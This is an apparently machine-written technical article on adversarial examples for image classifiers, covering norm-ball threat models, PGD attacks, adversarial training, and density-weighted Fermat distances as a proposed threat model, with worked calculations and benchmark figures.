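# Density-weighted distances as a threat model for adversarial examples

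## Adversarial examples, threat models and the data manifold

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed on purpose, within stated limits, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. In the usual illustration, an image-recognition network correctly labels a photograph of a horse, but returns "truck" after an attacker alters the pixels by amounts most people would not notice. Researchers measure how well a model withstands such attacks by allowing any change up to a fixed size and counting the inputs the model still gets right. Most of this work measures size with a norm, a formula that turns the list of pixel changes into a single number and does not depend on what real images look like. Density-weighted distances are a proposed replacement. They count a change as smaller where it passes through inputs that resemble real data, and larger where it passes through inputs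 that would hardly ever occur.

### Classifiers and threat models

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x, a point in d-dimensional space, and returns one label from a fixed list. The correct label of x is y. Most of the standard tests use CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs with ten labels, such as airplane and frog. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so d = 3,072. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) calls an attack untargeted if the attacker accepts any label other than y, and targeted if the attacker wants a particular wrong label. The standard scores are for untargeted attacks.

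*Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* (Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues, 2025) sets three conditions on an adversarial change. The changed input must still be one that the classifier is supposed to handle, its true label must stay the same, and the classifier must get it wrong. The condition on the true label matters because if an attacker alters a picture of a horse until it shows a truck, a classifier that answers "truck" is correct.

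A threat model specifies which changes an attacker may make to an input and what the attacker knows about the model. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide for people who test defences, also includes the attacker's goal. It argues that without a threat model, the claim that a defence works is either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. No useful classifier is robust to an attacker without limits, who can always succeed by swapping in a different photograph. If the limits are vague, the defender can dismiss each successful attack as out of bounds.

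*It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023), a survey of how training data affect robustness, classifies attackers by what they know. White-box attackers can use everything about the model and its training, grey-box attackers have partial information, and black-box attackers see at most the model's outputs. Most evaluations grant white-box access because it permits the strongest attacks, according to *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025). *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), which demonstrated attacks on seven published defences, warns against placing unrealistic constraints on the attacker, particularly artificial limits on computing time. Anyone who proposes a new restriction on the attacker, including a restriction to realistic-looking data, needs to address that warning.

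With these pieces in place, robust accuracy has a short definition. Let S(x) be the set of inputs that the attacker may submit in place of x, and let D be the data distribution. Then

$$\text{RobustAcc}(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\,\min_{x' \in S(x)} \mathbf{1}\{f(x') = y\}\right].$$

The term in curly brackets is 1 when the classifier is right and 0 when it is wrong. Its minimum over S(x) is 1 only if the classifier is right at every point in S(x), so a test image scores 0 if even one point is misclassified. The expectation averages this minimum over the data distribution D, which a test set approximates in practice. Ordinary accuracy, called clean accuracy in the literature, is the special case where S(x) contains only x. Enlarging S(x) can lower the score but never raise it.

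The formula compares f(x′) with y, the label of the original input, without checking whether y is still the right label for x′. Muthukumar and colleagues therefore describe robust accuracy as a measure of stability rather than correctness. Whoever chooses S(x) has to make sure that y is the true label for every point in the set. If some x′ in S(x) has a different true label, the test rewards a classifier for incorrectly predicting y at that point.

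### The norm ball

The usual choice of S(x) is a norm ball, meaning all inputs whose difference from the original has an ℓp norm of at most ε:

$$S(x) = \{x' : \|x'-x\|_p \le \varepsilon\}, \qquad \|\delta\|_p = \Big(\sum_i |\delta_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

The budget ε is the size of the largest perturbation allowed. For p = 2, the norm is straight-line length and the ball is round. The ℓ∞ norm, the limit as p grows, is the largest change to any single colour value, and its ball is a cube. With colour values scaled from 0 to 1, the usual budgets on CIFAR-10 are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 0.5 in ℓ2.

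Image files usually store each colour value as one of 256 levels, so an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 lets the attacker shift every value by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range. That sounds tiny, but there are 3,072 values to shift. An attacker who uses the full allowance on all of them makes a change whose ℓ2 length is

$$\sqrt{3072 \times (8/255)^2} = \sqrt{3072} \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 55.43 \times 0.0314 \approx 1.74,$$

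roughly three and a half times the customary ℓ2 budget. The mismatch also runs the other way. Inside the ℓ2 ball an attacker may spend the whole 0.5 on one colour value and move it by half its range, about sixteen times what the cube allows. Robustness in one ball is therefore no guarantee of robustness in the other, even though both balls supposedly contain only "small" changes.

### Searching the ball, and training against the search

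Nobody can check the whole ball. With seventeen choices for each colour value (up to eight levels either way, or no change), the cube around a typical image holds about 10 to the power of 3,780 distinct images. A gradient attack climbs instead. The loss L is the quantity that training drives down, and it is large when the network gives the correct label little weight. A white-box attacker holds the network fixed and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives, for each colour value, the direction of change that raises the loss. The attacker moves every value a small step α that way, pulls the result back to the nearest point of the ball if it has strayed outside, and repeats:

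$$\delta^{t} = \text{proj}\left(\delta^{t-1} + \alpha\,\text{sign}\,\nabla_{\delta} L(f(x+\delta^{t-1}), y)\right).$$

This method is called projected gradient descent, or PGD, because it descends the negative of the loss. For the cube, projection means clipping each change to ±8/255. PGD can get stuck at a local maximum of the loss, and it fails if a defence makes the gradient uninformative. An image that the model classifies correctly under one attack may still be misclassified under a better one, so an attack gives only an upper estimate of robust accuracy. There is an example in the documentation for *RobustBench*, a public leaderboard and library of robust models by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues. On fifty CIFAR-10 images, one model's accuracy was 58% under a simple PGD attack, and it fell to 52% under two stronger gradient attacks from AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that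 has become the standard test.

Adversarial training turns the attack into a teacher. At each training step the researcher attacks the current network on a batch of images, then adjusts the network's weights θ to lower the loss on the attacked images under their correct labels:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{x' \in S(x)} L(f_\theta(x'), y)\right].$$

The worst-case image changes whenever the weights change, so it is not obvious that adversarial training should work. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) justifies it with Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation. For continuously differentiable functions, the theorem shows that the gradient at the worst-case input gives a direction that reduces the worst-case loss. PGD finds only an approximate worst case, so the theorem supports the method but does not guarantee the outcome.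 In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues estimate that a training step with the common ten-step attack takes nine times as much compute as an ordinary one, and they trained their best model on 300 million synthetic images. The set S(x) is now used in both training and testing, and a model trained on one set is not guaranteed to be robust on another.

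### Why the norm ball became the standard

ℓp norms are used largely because they are convenient. Muthukumar and colleagues note that an ℓp norm is the same for every task, is easy to compute, and gives a set onto which an attack can project efficiently. It also needs no model of the data, so two laboratories that both specify "ℓ∞, 8/255" are using the same test. They could not be sure of this if each first had to fit a model to its own training set.

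The norm ball's simple shape also lets researchers sometimes prove that no point inside it changes a classifier's answer. Such proofs give a lower bound on robust accuracy, while attacks give an upper bound. RobustBench lists a small verified network with a provable robust accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy under attack of 32.64%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those figures. Making the network verifiable greatly reduces its ordinary accuracy, to only 44.73% on unaltered images.

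By 2021 the CIFAR-10 test at 8/255 was the most commonly reported task on the leaderboard, according to *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021), and the experiments in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) still use it. In the spring of 2026 the best robust accuracy on that task stood at 73.71%. These are the leaderboard's figures for the leader and three models to set beside it:

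| Model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack | Robust accuracy, strongest known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, no defence | 94.78% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* | 87.14% | 44.04% | 44.04% |
| MeanSparse | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |

MeanSparse is an operator that its developers added to the network of Bartoldson and colleagues. It appears to add 1.5 points of robustness, but the gain disappears under an attack designed to work around the operator. In *VanillaBench*, a study of how much clean accuracy models lose when they are made robust, Bunzel (2026) names MeanSparse as the most robust model using only the AutoAttack column; the last column is safer to quote. Bunzel also counts 98 robust models on this task, none published after 2024, with a mean robust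 accuracy of 53.44%. Robust accuracy is now far above zero, but it has barely changed for two years, and an attacker with a budget of eight colour levels still defeats the best listed model on more than a quarter of images.

### Density and the data manifold

A norm ball has the same shape and size around every input, regardless of where the data lie. The density of the data distribution at a point is the probability that a new data point lands in a very small ball around it, divided by the ball's volume. Density is comparatively high at clear photographs of horses and close to zero at the same photographs under heavy television static. Xiong and colleagues report in their survey that adversarial examples commonly occur in low-density regions, which they find unsurprising because a classifier has seen few samples there. Most of the work they surveyed tested only images, so the pattern may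 not hold for other kinds of data.

The data manifold is the low-dimensional set on or near which real data are assumed to lie. If every data point fell on a curve drawn on a sheet of paper, each point would have two coordinates, but its distance along the curve would be enough to locate it. The paper is the ambient space, of dimension 2, and the curve is a manifold of dimension 1. A small step along the curve is on-manifold, and a step onto the blank paper is off-manifold. The codimension is the ambient dimension minus the manifold dimension, here 2 − 1 = 1, and it counts the independent directions that lead away from the data. If 30 numbers (an invented figure) were enough to describe the variation among images close to a given CIFAR-10 image, the codimension would be 3,072 − 30 = 3,042, and almost every independent direction open to an attacker would lead off the manifold.

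The data manifold and the data density are related but different. If the data lay exactly on a curve, which has no area, the density per unit of area would be infinite on the curve and zero everywhere else. Real data are better described as a thin band around the curve, densest in the middle and sparser on either side. Density also varies along the band. It may be high where there are many pictures of cats and where there are many of dogs, but very low between them. A path along the curve from the cats to the dogs then crosses a region where data are scarce without ever leaving the manifold. Measuring density reveals this sparse region, which a test of whether inputs are on the manifold would miss.

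In this picture, the ℓ2 norm ball is a disc of radius ε centred on a data point. It contains a short arc of the curve and a lot of blank paper, and all of its points count equally in the test. Critics object both to what the disc includes and to what it excludes. The allowed set could instead be the arc alone, or a region that extends far along the dark parts of the band and barely at all across the blank paper, which is roughly what a density-weighted distance would produce. The formula for robust accuracy works with any of these as S(x), and the same classifier can score differently on each, so we have to choose which set to test on.

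## What a norm ball lets in and what it leaves out

Critics of the norm ball tend to make three complaints together. They object that the ball consists almost entirely of inputs that never occur as data, that a large enough ball contains inputs whose true label differs from the original input's, and that the ball excludes large but harmless changes, such as blurring a photograph or shifting it sideways. Each complaint needs its own evidence, and a density-based distance would address some better than others.

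### Most of the ball is empty

In *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) assume that each class lies on its own k-dimensional manifold inside the d-dimensional input space, and they let an attacker start anywhere on the data manifold and move up to ε. A robust classifier must then be right everywhere within ε of the manifold, a region they call a tube. The tube around a curve on a sheet of paper is a ribbon of width 2ε. The curve has no area, so a classifier can label every point on it correctly and still be wrong across most of the ribbon. A higher codimension (d − k) makes this worse, because ordinary training includes no examples in the extra directions.

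Khoury and Hadfield-Menell tested how codimension affects robustness on two concentric circles, one for each class, with radii 1 and 3. They drew 1,000 random training points from each circle, then raised the codimension by adding coordinates that were zero at every data point. The extra coordinates hold no information, so telling the circles apart is no harder. Yet as the codimension rose, ordinarily trained networks became steadily less robust to two gradient attacks, on average over 20 trainings. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the label of the closest training point, still labelled the attacked points correctly. This comparison slightly favours the nearest-neighbour classifier because the attacks targeted the networks, but they also prove that nearest neighbour is robust when the training points are dense enough.

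Adversarial training ought to help, since it adds examples from off the manifold. The trouble is how little of the tube it reaches. Let X be the set of training points, |X| their number, and vol_k(M) the size of the manifold measured in its own dimension (length for a curve, area for a surface). The balls of radius ε around the training points then cover at most this share of the tube:

$$|X|\cdot\frac{V_d}{V_{d-k}}\cdot\frac{\varepsilon^k}{\mathrm{vol}_k(M)}.$$

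Here V_m is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in m dimensions. With k, ε and the training set fixed, the share goes to zero as d grows. If the data lie on a flat two-dimensional sheet and the training points form a grid just dense enough for the balls to cover it, every possible data point lies inside some ball and the bound simplifies to π/d. The balls then cover at most 31% of the tube in 10 dimensions, and at most 0.1% in the 3,072 dimensions of CIFAR-10.

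The same geometry makes training on balls wasteful. Take two parallel flat sheets of dimension k, one for each class, a distance of 2 apart, so that the best boundary runs at distance 1 from each. Consider a point at height ε above one sheet, and suppose the nearest training point on that sheet is a sideways distance δ away. The straight-line distance between them is √(ε² + δ²). A learner that guarantees the right answer only within radius 1 of each training point needs this distance to be at most 1, so δ can be at most √(1 − ε²). Nearest neighbour only needs the correct sheet's training point to be closer than the other sheet, which is 2 − ε away, and that allows δ up to 2√(1 − ε). The number of training points needed grows like 1/δ to the power of k, so the ball-based learner needs

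$$\left(\frac{2}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon}}\right)^{k} \ge 2^{k/2}$$

times as many. With the invented figure of k = 30 from earlier, that is at least 32,768 times as many.

The theorem covers only a learner with no guarantee outside its training balls, and a real network does not behave arbitrarily there. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell want the classifier to be right throughout the tube, and they fault the training balls for covering too little of it, so they do not oppose testing off the manifold. Their geometry does not determine whether the empty part of the ball should count in a test.

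### How far attacks leave the manifold

An attacker inside a mostly empty ball might still find adversarial examples near the data. In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018) measured where ordinary attacks end up relative to the data manifold. They built a dataset, FONTS, by randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. Because they had written the generating process, they knew the manifold exactly. For each adversarial example, they kept the original letter and typeface and searched for the shift, shear, scale and rotation that gave the closest clean image. The manifold is unknown for EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, so they approximated it near each test image by the flat subspace through that image's 50 nearest neighbours.

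The attack was PGD with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3. On FONTS, the closest clean image to each adversarial example was almost always the original test image. On both datasets, the distance to the manifold was about equal to the length of the perturbation, so the perturbations had almost no component along the manifold and left it at nearly a right angle.

A random perturbation would also point mostly off the approximate manifold. An EMNIST image has 784 pixels, and a random direction in 784 dimensions has, on average, only 50/784 of its squared length in any given 50-dimensional subspace. The component off the manifold would therefore have about 97% of the perturbation's length. The near-right angle shows that attacks move images away from the data, but it does not by itself show that the classifier is especially weak in those directions.

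Shamir, Melamed and BenShmuel (2021), in *The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning*, claim that it is. They picture the decision boundary, where the network's answer changes, as a thin metal sheet. Training first pulls the sheet close to the image manifold and then hammers shallow dimples into it, so that it passes just below the training images of one class and just above those of the other. To change the network's answer, an attacker only has to push an image a short way through the sheet. They make three claims that can be tested:

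- natural images lie on a manifold of far lower dimension than the input space;
- decision boundaries pass very close to that manifold;
- the gradient of the network's confidence is large and roughly perpendicular to the manifold.

They take the manifold's low dimension as common knowledge. To show that the boundary is close to the manifold, they rely mainly on the known fact that almost every natural image has an adversarial example nearby. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a boundary could pass near every image without running alongside the manifold. Their main experiments test whether the gradient is perpendicular to the manifold. They approximated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to k numbers and then reconstructs it, and divided the length of each adversarial perturbation by the length of its on-manifold part. Unlike Stutz and colleagues,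 they compared this ratio with the √(n/k) expected of a random direction, where n is the number of values in an image. They also measured how much of the attack's effect came from the on-manifold part, and how much further an attack had to go if it could move only along the manifold.

| Dataset | Ratio for a random direction | Ratio for an attack | Effect of the on-manifold part | Distance of an on-manifold attack, relative to an unrestricted one |
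|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 7 | 3.68 | 8% | 3.64 times |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.89 | 5.59 | 4% | 6.23 times |
| ImageNet (large photographs) | 6.48 | 5.5 | 2% | 5.70 times |

CIFAR-10 was the only dataset on which attacks pointed off the manifold more than a random direction would. Shamir and colleagues suggest that MNIST is an exception because a linear classifier already works well on it, but attacks on ImageNet also pointed off the manifold less than a random direction would.

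The last two columns are close to what the gradient alone predicts. If the network is roughly linear near the image, the best attack follows the gradient. When the gradient is R times as long as its on-manifold part, an attack confined to the manifold has to travel R times as far as an unrestricted one, and the on-manifold part of the unrestricted attack supplies 1/R² of its effect. For R = 5.59, that predicts 5.59 times the distance and 3.2% of the effect, close to the measured 6.23 times and 4%. Synthetic data give better evidence that attacks favor off-manifold directions more than chance would. When Shamir and colleagues generated images from 128 numbers through curved mappings, the ratio reached 18 for one mapping and 33 for another, against about 4.9 for a random direction. On natural images, attacks seem to leave the manifold mostly because nearly all directions lead off it.

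### A cleaner test, and a puzzle about dimension

Kindermans and Staats (2022), in *When adversarial examples are excusable*, revisited the idea that adversarial examples succeed by leaving the manifold. They generated 60 × 60 images of curves and trained a network to tell whether a curve crosses itself. A program can compute the true label for any curve, so they could train on 66 million images and check whether an attack had changed that label. Attacking along the manifold, by altering the numbers that generate each curve, only lowered accuracy from 98.75% to 94.8% at the most damaging of nine attack sizes. A pixel attack of ℓ2 length 0.15, which is very hard to spot, lowered it to 12.86%.

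Their results mostly support the off-manifold account, at least for these curves. When they added random noise to the training images, so that the space around each curve was no longer empty of training data, accuracy under the same pixel attack rose to 92.84%. Most of the remaining errors were on curves close to the true boundary between the two classes, and people find those curves difficult too.

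Kindermans and Staats are cautious about extending this to photographs. At 120 × 120 pixels, with the attack scaled up to keep the same strength per pixel, the noise-trained network's accuracy was 88.52%, but earlier work by Gilmer and colleagues had found a similar defence much less effective on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. It is also very hard to say which photographs are off-manifold, because different lenses and compression methods introduce their own distortions. And an attack does not strictly need to leave the manifold, since both Gilmer and colleagues and Stutz and colleagues found errors on it.

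There is a more sweeping explanation, on which high dimension alone makes adversarial examples inevitable. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, examined whether theorems of this kind apply to real images. In one of them, by Shafahi and colleagues, inputs are points in a cube with sides of length 1, and the classifier assigns a given class less than half of the cube's volume. An input from that class is then misclassified, or has an adversarial example within ℓ2 distance ε, with probability at least

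$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon},$$

where U is the highest density that the class reaches anywhere. If U stays moderate while the budget ε grows with the dimension, the probability approaches 1 for every classifier. But a class packed into a tiny volume must have an enormous density there. U then swamps the exponential term, the bound drops below zero, and the theorem no longer rules anything out.

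Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues estimated these volumes for images of vegetable seeds, images of food, and AI-generated images sorted by the model that made them. They drew a box around the images of each class, aligned with the directions in which the images vary most, and wrote its volume as e^(−λn), where n is the number of colour values. For the seeds at 32 × 32 pixels, λ averaged 0.80, so the box for a typical class fills about 10^(−1,067) of the cube. λ increased with resolution.

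The exact volumes deserve little trust, because the team had to fill out each seed class with about 100 altered copies of each of 300 originals. This imprecision hardly matters for the theorem, because at the attack sizes they observed, λ would have to be about 0.0003 or less for the bound to become informative. The results therefore strongly support the emptiness complaint, but they leave the claim that dimension makes adversarial examples inevitable without a proof for images like these.

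Attacks still became easier as the dimension increased. The team trained networks with several architectures and defences on the same images at four resolutions, then attacked the most robust network at each resolution. From 64 × 64 to 400 × 400 pixels, the mean squared change per colour value needed for 90% of attacks to succeed fell by a factor of about 6 on the food photographs and more than 20 on the AI-generated pictures.

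This result depends heavily on how we measure the perturbation's size. The larger images have 39 times as many values, so the ℓ2 length of the required perturbation grew by a factor of about 2.6 on the food photographs. The larger images would therefore have seemed safer in a test with one fixed ℓ2 budget.

The codimension argument is one possible explanation. Enlarging the same photographs adds pixels much faster than it adds new kinds of variation, so the codimension presumably rises. However, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues did not measure the manifold's dimension, and they leave open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the design of the networks.

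### Changed labels inside the ball

The perturbations discussed so far leave the true label unchanged. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) studies invariance-based adversarial examples, which are inputs changed so that their true label is different but the classifier's output stays the same. In one example, changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5, but robust models still classify it as a 3, which robust accuracy counts as correct.

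They made such images from MNIST digits by finding the closest training image of a different digit, after small shifts and rotations to align the two, and moving the original towards it as far as the budget allowed. They also made some images by hand. People judged the results, and an attack counted as successful if more than 70% of them agreed on a new label. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, the automated attack succeeded on 21% of images and the manual one on 26%. At 0.4, the rates were 37% and 88%.

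They tested the images made at 0.4 on a network whose designers had proved that, for 87% of test images, no change within that budget could move it off the correct original label. The network's labels matched people's on 60% of the automated examples and 12% of the manual ones, the latter being about the rate expected from guessing among ten digits. The proof was correct, but the set it covered included images of other digits.

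This complaint depends heavily on the budget. On a scale from 0 to 1, a budget of 0.4 is nearly thirteen times the 8/255 customary on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only image task on which anyone had achieved strong robustness, and they expect other tasks to show the same trade-off once models withstand larger perturbations. Their ImageNet example, which replaces a goldfinch with a pineapple, needs a change of ℓ2 length 19, so it is weak evidence about the budgets in use now. On MNIST, however, even models trained to withstand changes of less than 0.1 were more likely than undefended models to keep their prediction when the correct label had changed, so the problem begins well before the ball contains many other digits.

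Shrinking the ball does not solve the problem, because it also excludes harmless changes that the test should cover. For an image x, let ε* be the size of the smallest change that gives it a different true label, and suppose that some larger change leaves the label the same. A budget below ε* leaves the harmless change untested, while a budget above ε* rewards the classifier for ignoring a real change of label. No single radius avoids both errors, and harmless changes larger than ε* are easy to find for photographs.

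### Harmless changes outside the ball

A shift is enough. Take a black 32 × 32 colour image with a white vertical line one pixel wide, and move the line one pixel to the right. One column goes from white to black and the next from black to white, so 2 × 32 × 3 = 192 values change by 1. The ℓ2 length of the change is √192 ≈ 13.9, nearly 28 times the customary budget of 0.5. Blurring costs less but is still far outside. If the line spreads evenly over three columns, its centre falls by 2/3 and each neighbour rises by 1/3, which gives

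$$\sqrt{96\times\left(\tfrac{4}{9}+\tfrac{1}{9}+\tfrac{1}{9}\right)}=\sqrt{64}=8.$$

This is an extreme image, and a smooth patch of sky would hardly change under either operation. But most photographs have edges, and moving an edge changes the pixels it crosses by the full difference in brightness between its two sides, all of which counts toward the norm. The attack by Tramèr and colleagues relies on small shifts and rotations preserving the digit. In FONTS, shifts and rotations are among the movements that generate the manifold. A classifier can therefore score well inside the norm ball without being tested on the changes that photographs most often undergo.

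### Low density is not a changed label

A density-weighted distance would most directly answer the complaint that a norm ball is mostly empty, because steps off the manifold quickly use up the budget, which excludes most of the ordinary ball from the test. The excluded inputs may still belong in the test, since an attacker may be free to submit any input. A distance that depended only on density would also give no basis for treating a harmful perturbation differently from an equally likely harmless one. For example, Kindermans and Staats found that their pixel attack did far more damage than random noise of the same length, although both were equally likely under the noise they had used in training.

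A density-weighted distance helps exclude images whose true label has changed, but only where a sparse region separates the classes. If such a region lies between cats and dogs, any path from one to the other is long, and a moderate distance limit keeps the attacker on the correct side. Some classes have no such gap. Kindermans and Staats point out that a handwritten 7 and a handwritten 1 can be impossible to tell apart. When Shamir and colleagues confined an attack to the manifold, it closed the top of a 7 into a loop, and the result looked like a 9 to people as well. A distance that shortens paths through dense regions could bring such images closer together and put more images with changed labels inside the allowed set.

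Density contains no information about labels, so Stutz and colleagues add a separate condition when they define an on-manifold adversarial example: the original label must still be the most probable one under the true data distribution. Tramèr and colleagues prove a more general point. Building a distance that always places inputs with the same label closer together than inputs with different labels is as hard as solving the classification task, because anyone with that distance and one labelled example of each class could classify every input perfectly by choosing the nearest example. Conversely, they note that people can agree on the label of an input that has zero probability of occurring as data. An ordinary adversarial image of a horse may be such an input, since it still shows a horse but has negligible density.

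A density-weighted distance only partly resolves the complaint about excluded changes. If a dataset contains objects at many positions, a path of small shifts can stay among plausible images, so the distance for the whole shift can be short. For blur, the distance depends on which photographs were collected. A blurred horse may be close to a sharp one if the dataset includes out-of-focus photographs, but if every photograph is sharp, the blurred horse lies in an empty region and the distance would be large.

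## How a distance that favours dense regions is defined

We can move a photograph ten pixels to the right through a series of small shifts, or by fading the original into the shifted copy. The images partway through the fade are double exposures, which hardly ever occur as data. The fade is the straight line in pixel space, so the ℓ2 norm measures the length of that route. A density-weighted distance assigns every route a length that depends on the data density along it, and uses the smallest.

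### From path length to Fermat distance

A path from x to y is a curve γ(t) in the input space with γ(0) = x and γ(1) = y. Its Euclidean length is the sum of the lengths of its tiny steps, ‖γ′(t)‖ dt. The Fermat distance multiplies each step by a cost that depends on the density p at that point:

$$D_\beta(x,y)=\inf_{\gamma}\int_0^1 \frac{\|\gamma'(t)\|}{p(\gamma(t))^{\beta}}\,dt.$$

The symbol "inf" means the smallest weighted length that any path achieves or approaches, and a path that achieves it is a geodesic. To use this distance as a threat model, we let the attacker submit any x′ with D_β(x, x′) ≤ ε.

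The exponent β controls how strongly density affects distance. At β = 0, a step's weighted length is its Euclidean length. Where the density is a hundred times lower, the same step is ten times as long at β = 1/2 and a hundred times as long at β = 1. Borghini, Fernández and colleagues (2020) point out in *Intrinsic Persistent Homology via Density-Based Metric Learning* that if the data are spread evenly over a manifold, the weighted distance is a multiple of ordinary distance along the manifold. Multiplying p by a constant rescales all distances equally, so a budget is meaningful only relative to a reference density.

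Groisman, Jonckheere and Sapienza (2018), in *Nonhomogeneous Euclidean first-passage percolation and distance learning*, give a simple case where ordinary distance seems wrong. Half the data come from a Gaussian centred on 0 with variance 1, and half from a Gaussian centred on 10 with variance 2. The point 5 is midway between the centres, but they would like it to be closer to 10, whose cluster is more spread out. There is only one direct route between two points on a line, so density can change the route's weighted length but not the route itself. With β = 1/2, the density-weighted distance from 5 to 0 is nearly three times that from 5 to 10.

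The Fermat distance is named after Fermat's principle in optics, by which light takes the path of least time. Light travels 1.5 times slower in glass with a refractive index of 1.5 than in a vacuum, so a centimetre of that glass counts as 1.5 centimetres of vacuum. In the Fermat distance, p^(−β) replaces the refractive index, so a path of a given length counts as shorter where the data is denser.

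In two or more dimensions, geodesics bend. Sorrenson, Behrend-Uriarte and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Distances from Data with Normalizing Flows and Score Matching*, derive an equation for how they do so. For a point that moves along a geodesic at constant speed 1, it reduces to

$$\ddot\gamma=-\beta\,s_\perp(\gamma).$$

Here s is the score, the gradient of the log density, and s_⊥ is its component perpendicular to the path. The minus sign is consistent with geodesics favouring dense regions, because a path that bulges towards a dense region has to curve back to reach its endpoint.

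### Where the definition comes from

The idea began in semi-supervised learning, which trains a classifier on a few labelled examples and many unlabelled ones. In *Measure Based Regularization*, Bousquet, Chapelle and Hein (2003) wanted to use the cluster assumption that two points probably share a label if a path through dense regions connects them. They proposed dividing squared lengths by the density p, which multiplies the length of each step by p^(−1/2) and gives the Fermat distance with β = 1/2. Their experiments instead used a related smoothness penalty, which worked on a two-dimensional toy problem, but they report that their attempts on real data failed.

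Sajama and Orlitsky (2005), in *Estimating and Computing Density Based Distance Metrics*, estimated the density from samples and proved how fast the resulting distances converge. Bijral, Ratliff and Srebro (2012), in *Semi-supervised Learning with Density Based Distances*, allowed any weight that falls as density rises, then focused on powers of the density. They used the gaps between neighbouring data points in place of a separate density estimate. Groisman and colleagues gave the distance its present name and proved that a version computed from samples converges to it. It is still used mostly to group and label data. For example, Tan, Jian and Zang (2026), in *Semi-supervised Classification for Noisy Functional Data with Application to Astronomical Spectra*, apply it to the spectra of stars. None of these works proposes it as a limit on an attacker.

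When data lie exactly on a manifold, Groisman and colleagues define density per unit of the manifold's own area and allow only paths that stay on it. An image even slightly off the manifold is then unreachable at any budget, which matters more for a threat model than for clustering. To give ordinary adversarial examples a finite distance, we need a density that is positive throughout the input space, like the thin band described earlier. The rest of this section assumes such a density.

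### A straight band, worked in full

Suppose the data form a straight horizontal band in the plane. The density is uniform along the band and falls off across it as a Gaussian with standard deviation σ = 0.01. At height v above the centre line, the density is e^(−v²/2σ²) times its value on the line. We set β = 1/2 and choose units in which the density-weighted length of a step along the centre line equals its Euclidean length. The weighted length of a step at height v is then e^(v²/4σ²) times its Euclidean length. This factor is about 9.5 at 3σ and 8,100 at 6σ.

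An attacker who wants to move from the centre line to height h has to pass through every height in between. Going straight up does this with no sideways movement, so it is the cheapest path. Its cost is

$$\int_0^h e^{v^2/4\sigma^2}\,dv = 2\sigma\int_0^{h/2\sigma} e^{s^2}\,ds.$$

The density-weighted length is 0.081 for h = 3σ = 0.03, about 2.7 times the Euclidean length, and 28.9 for h = 6σ = 0.06, about 480 times the Euclidean length. It stays small over the first few hundredths because the perturbed input is still among the data, and after that it rises extremely fast.

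Setting the cost equal to the budget and solving for h gives the attacker's reach across the band:

| Budget, equal to the reach along the band | Reach across the band | Reach across, in multiples of σ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 | 0.0093 | 0.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.032 | 3.2 |
| 1 | 0.046 | 4.6 |

A budget of 0.1 thus allows a move of 0.1 along the band but only about 0.032 across it. An ℓ2 ball of radius 0.1 would reach 10σ from the centre line, where the density is about 2 × 10^(−22) of its value on the line. Raising the Fermat budget from 0.1 to 1 multiplies the attacker's reach by ten along the band but by less than one and a half across it.

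The band also shows that a detour through a dense region can have a smaller weighted length than a straight line. Take two points 0.1 apart, both 3σ above the centre line. The straight line between them has weighted length 0.1 × 9.5 = 0.95. Dropping to the centre line, travelling along it and climbing back gives 0.081 + 0.1 + 0.081 ≈ 0.26. The geodesic is shorter still, because it rounds off the two corners.

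### Very small balls are round

The weighted length of a step depends on where it is taken, not on its direction. Bousquet and colleagues explain that density is a single number at each point, so it can only stretch or shrink distances equally in all directions. A step off the manifold therefore adds no more weighted distance than a step of the same unweighted length along it until the attacker reaches a place where the density is lower.

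We can turn this into a statement about the allowed set. Within a small region around x, let p_min and p_max be the lowest and highest densities. Any path that stays in the region costs at least p_max^(−β) times its length and at most p_min^(−β) times its length. As the region shrinks, both factors approach p(x)^(−β), so for nearby points

$$D_\beta(x,x')\approx p(x)^{-\beta}\,\|x'-x\|_2.$$

A ball with a small budget ε is therefore very nearly an ordinary round ball of radius ε·p(x)^β. In the first two rows of the table, it reaches almost the same distance across the band as along it. The radius also varies between inputs. It is about 9.5 times smaller around a data point 3σ from the centre line than around one on the line, so the same budget gives an attacker less room around unusual inputs.

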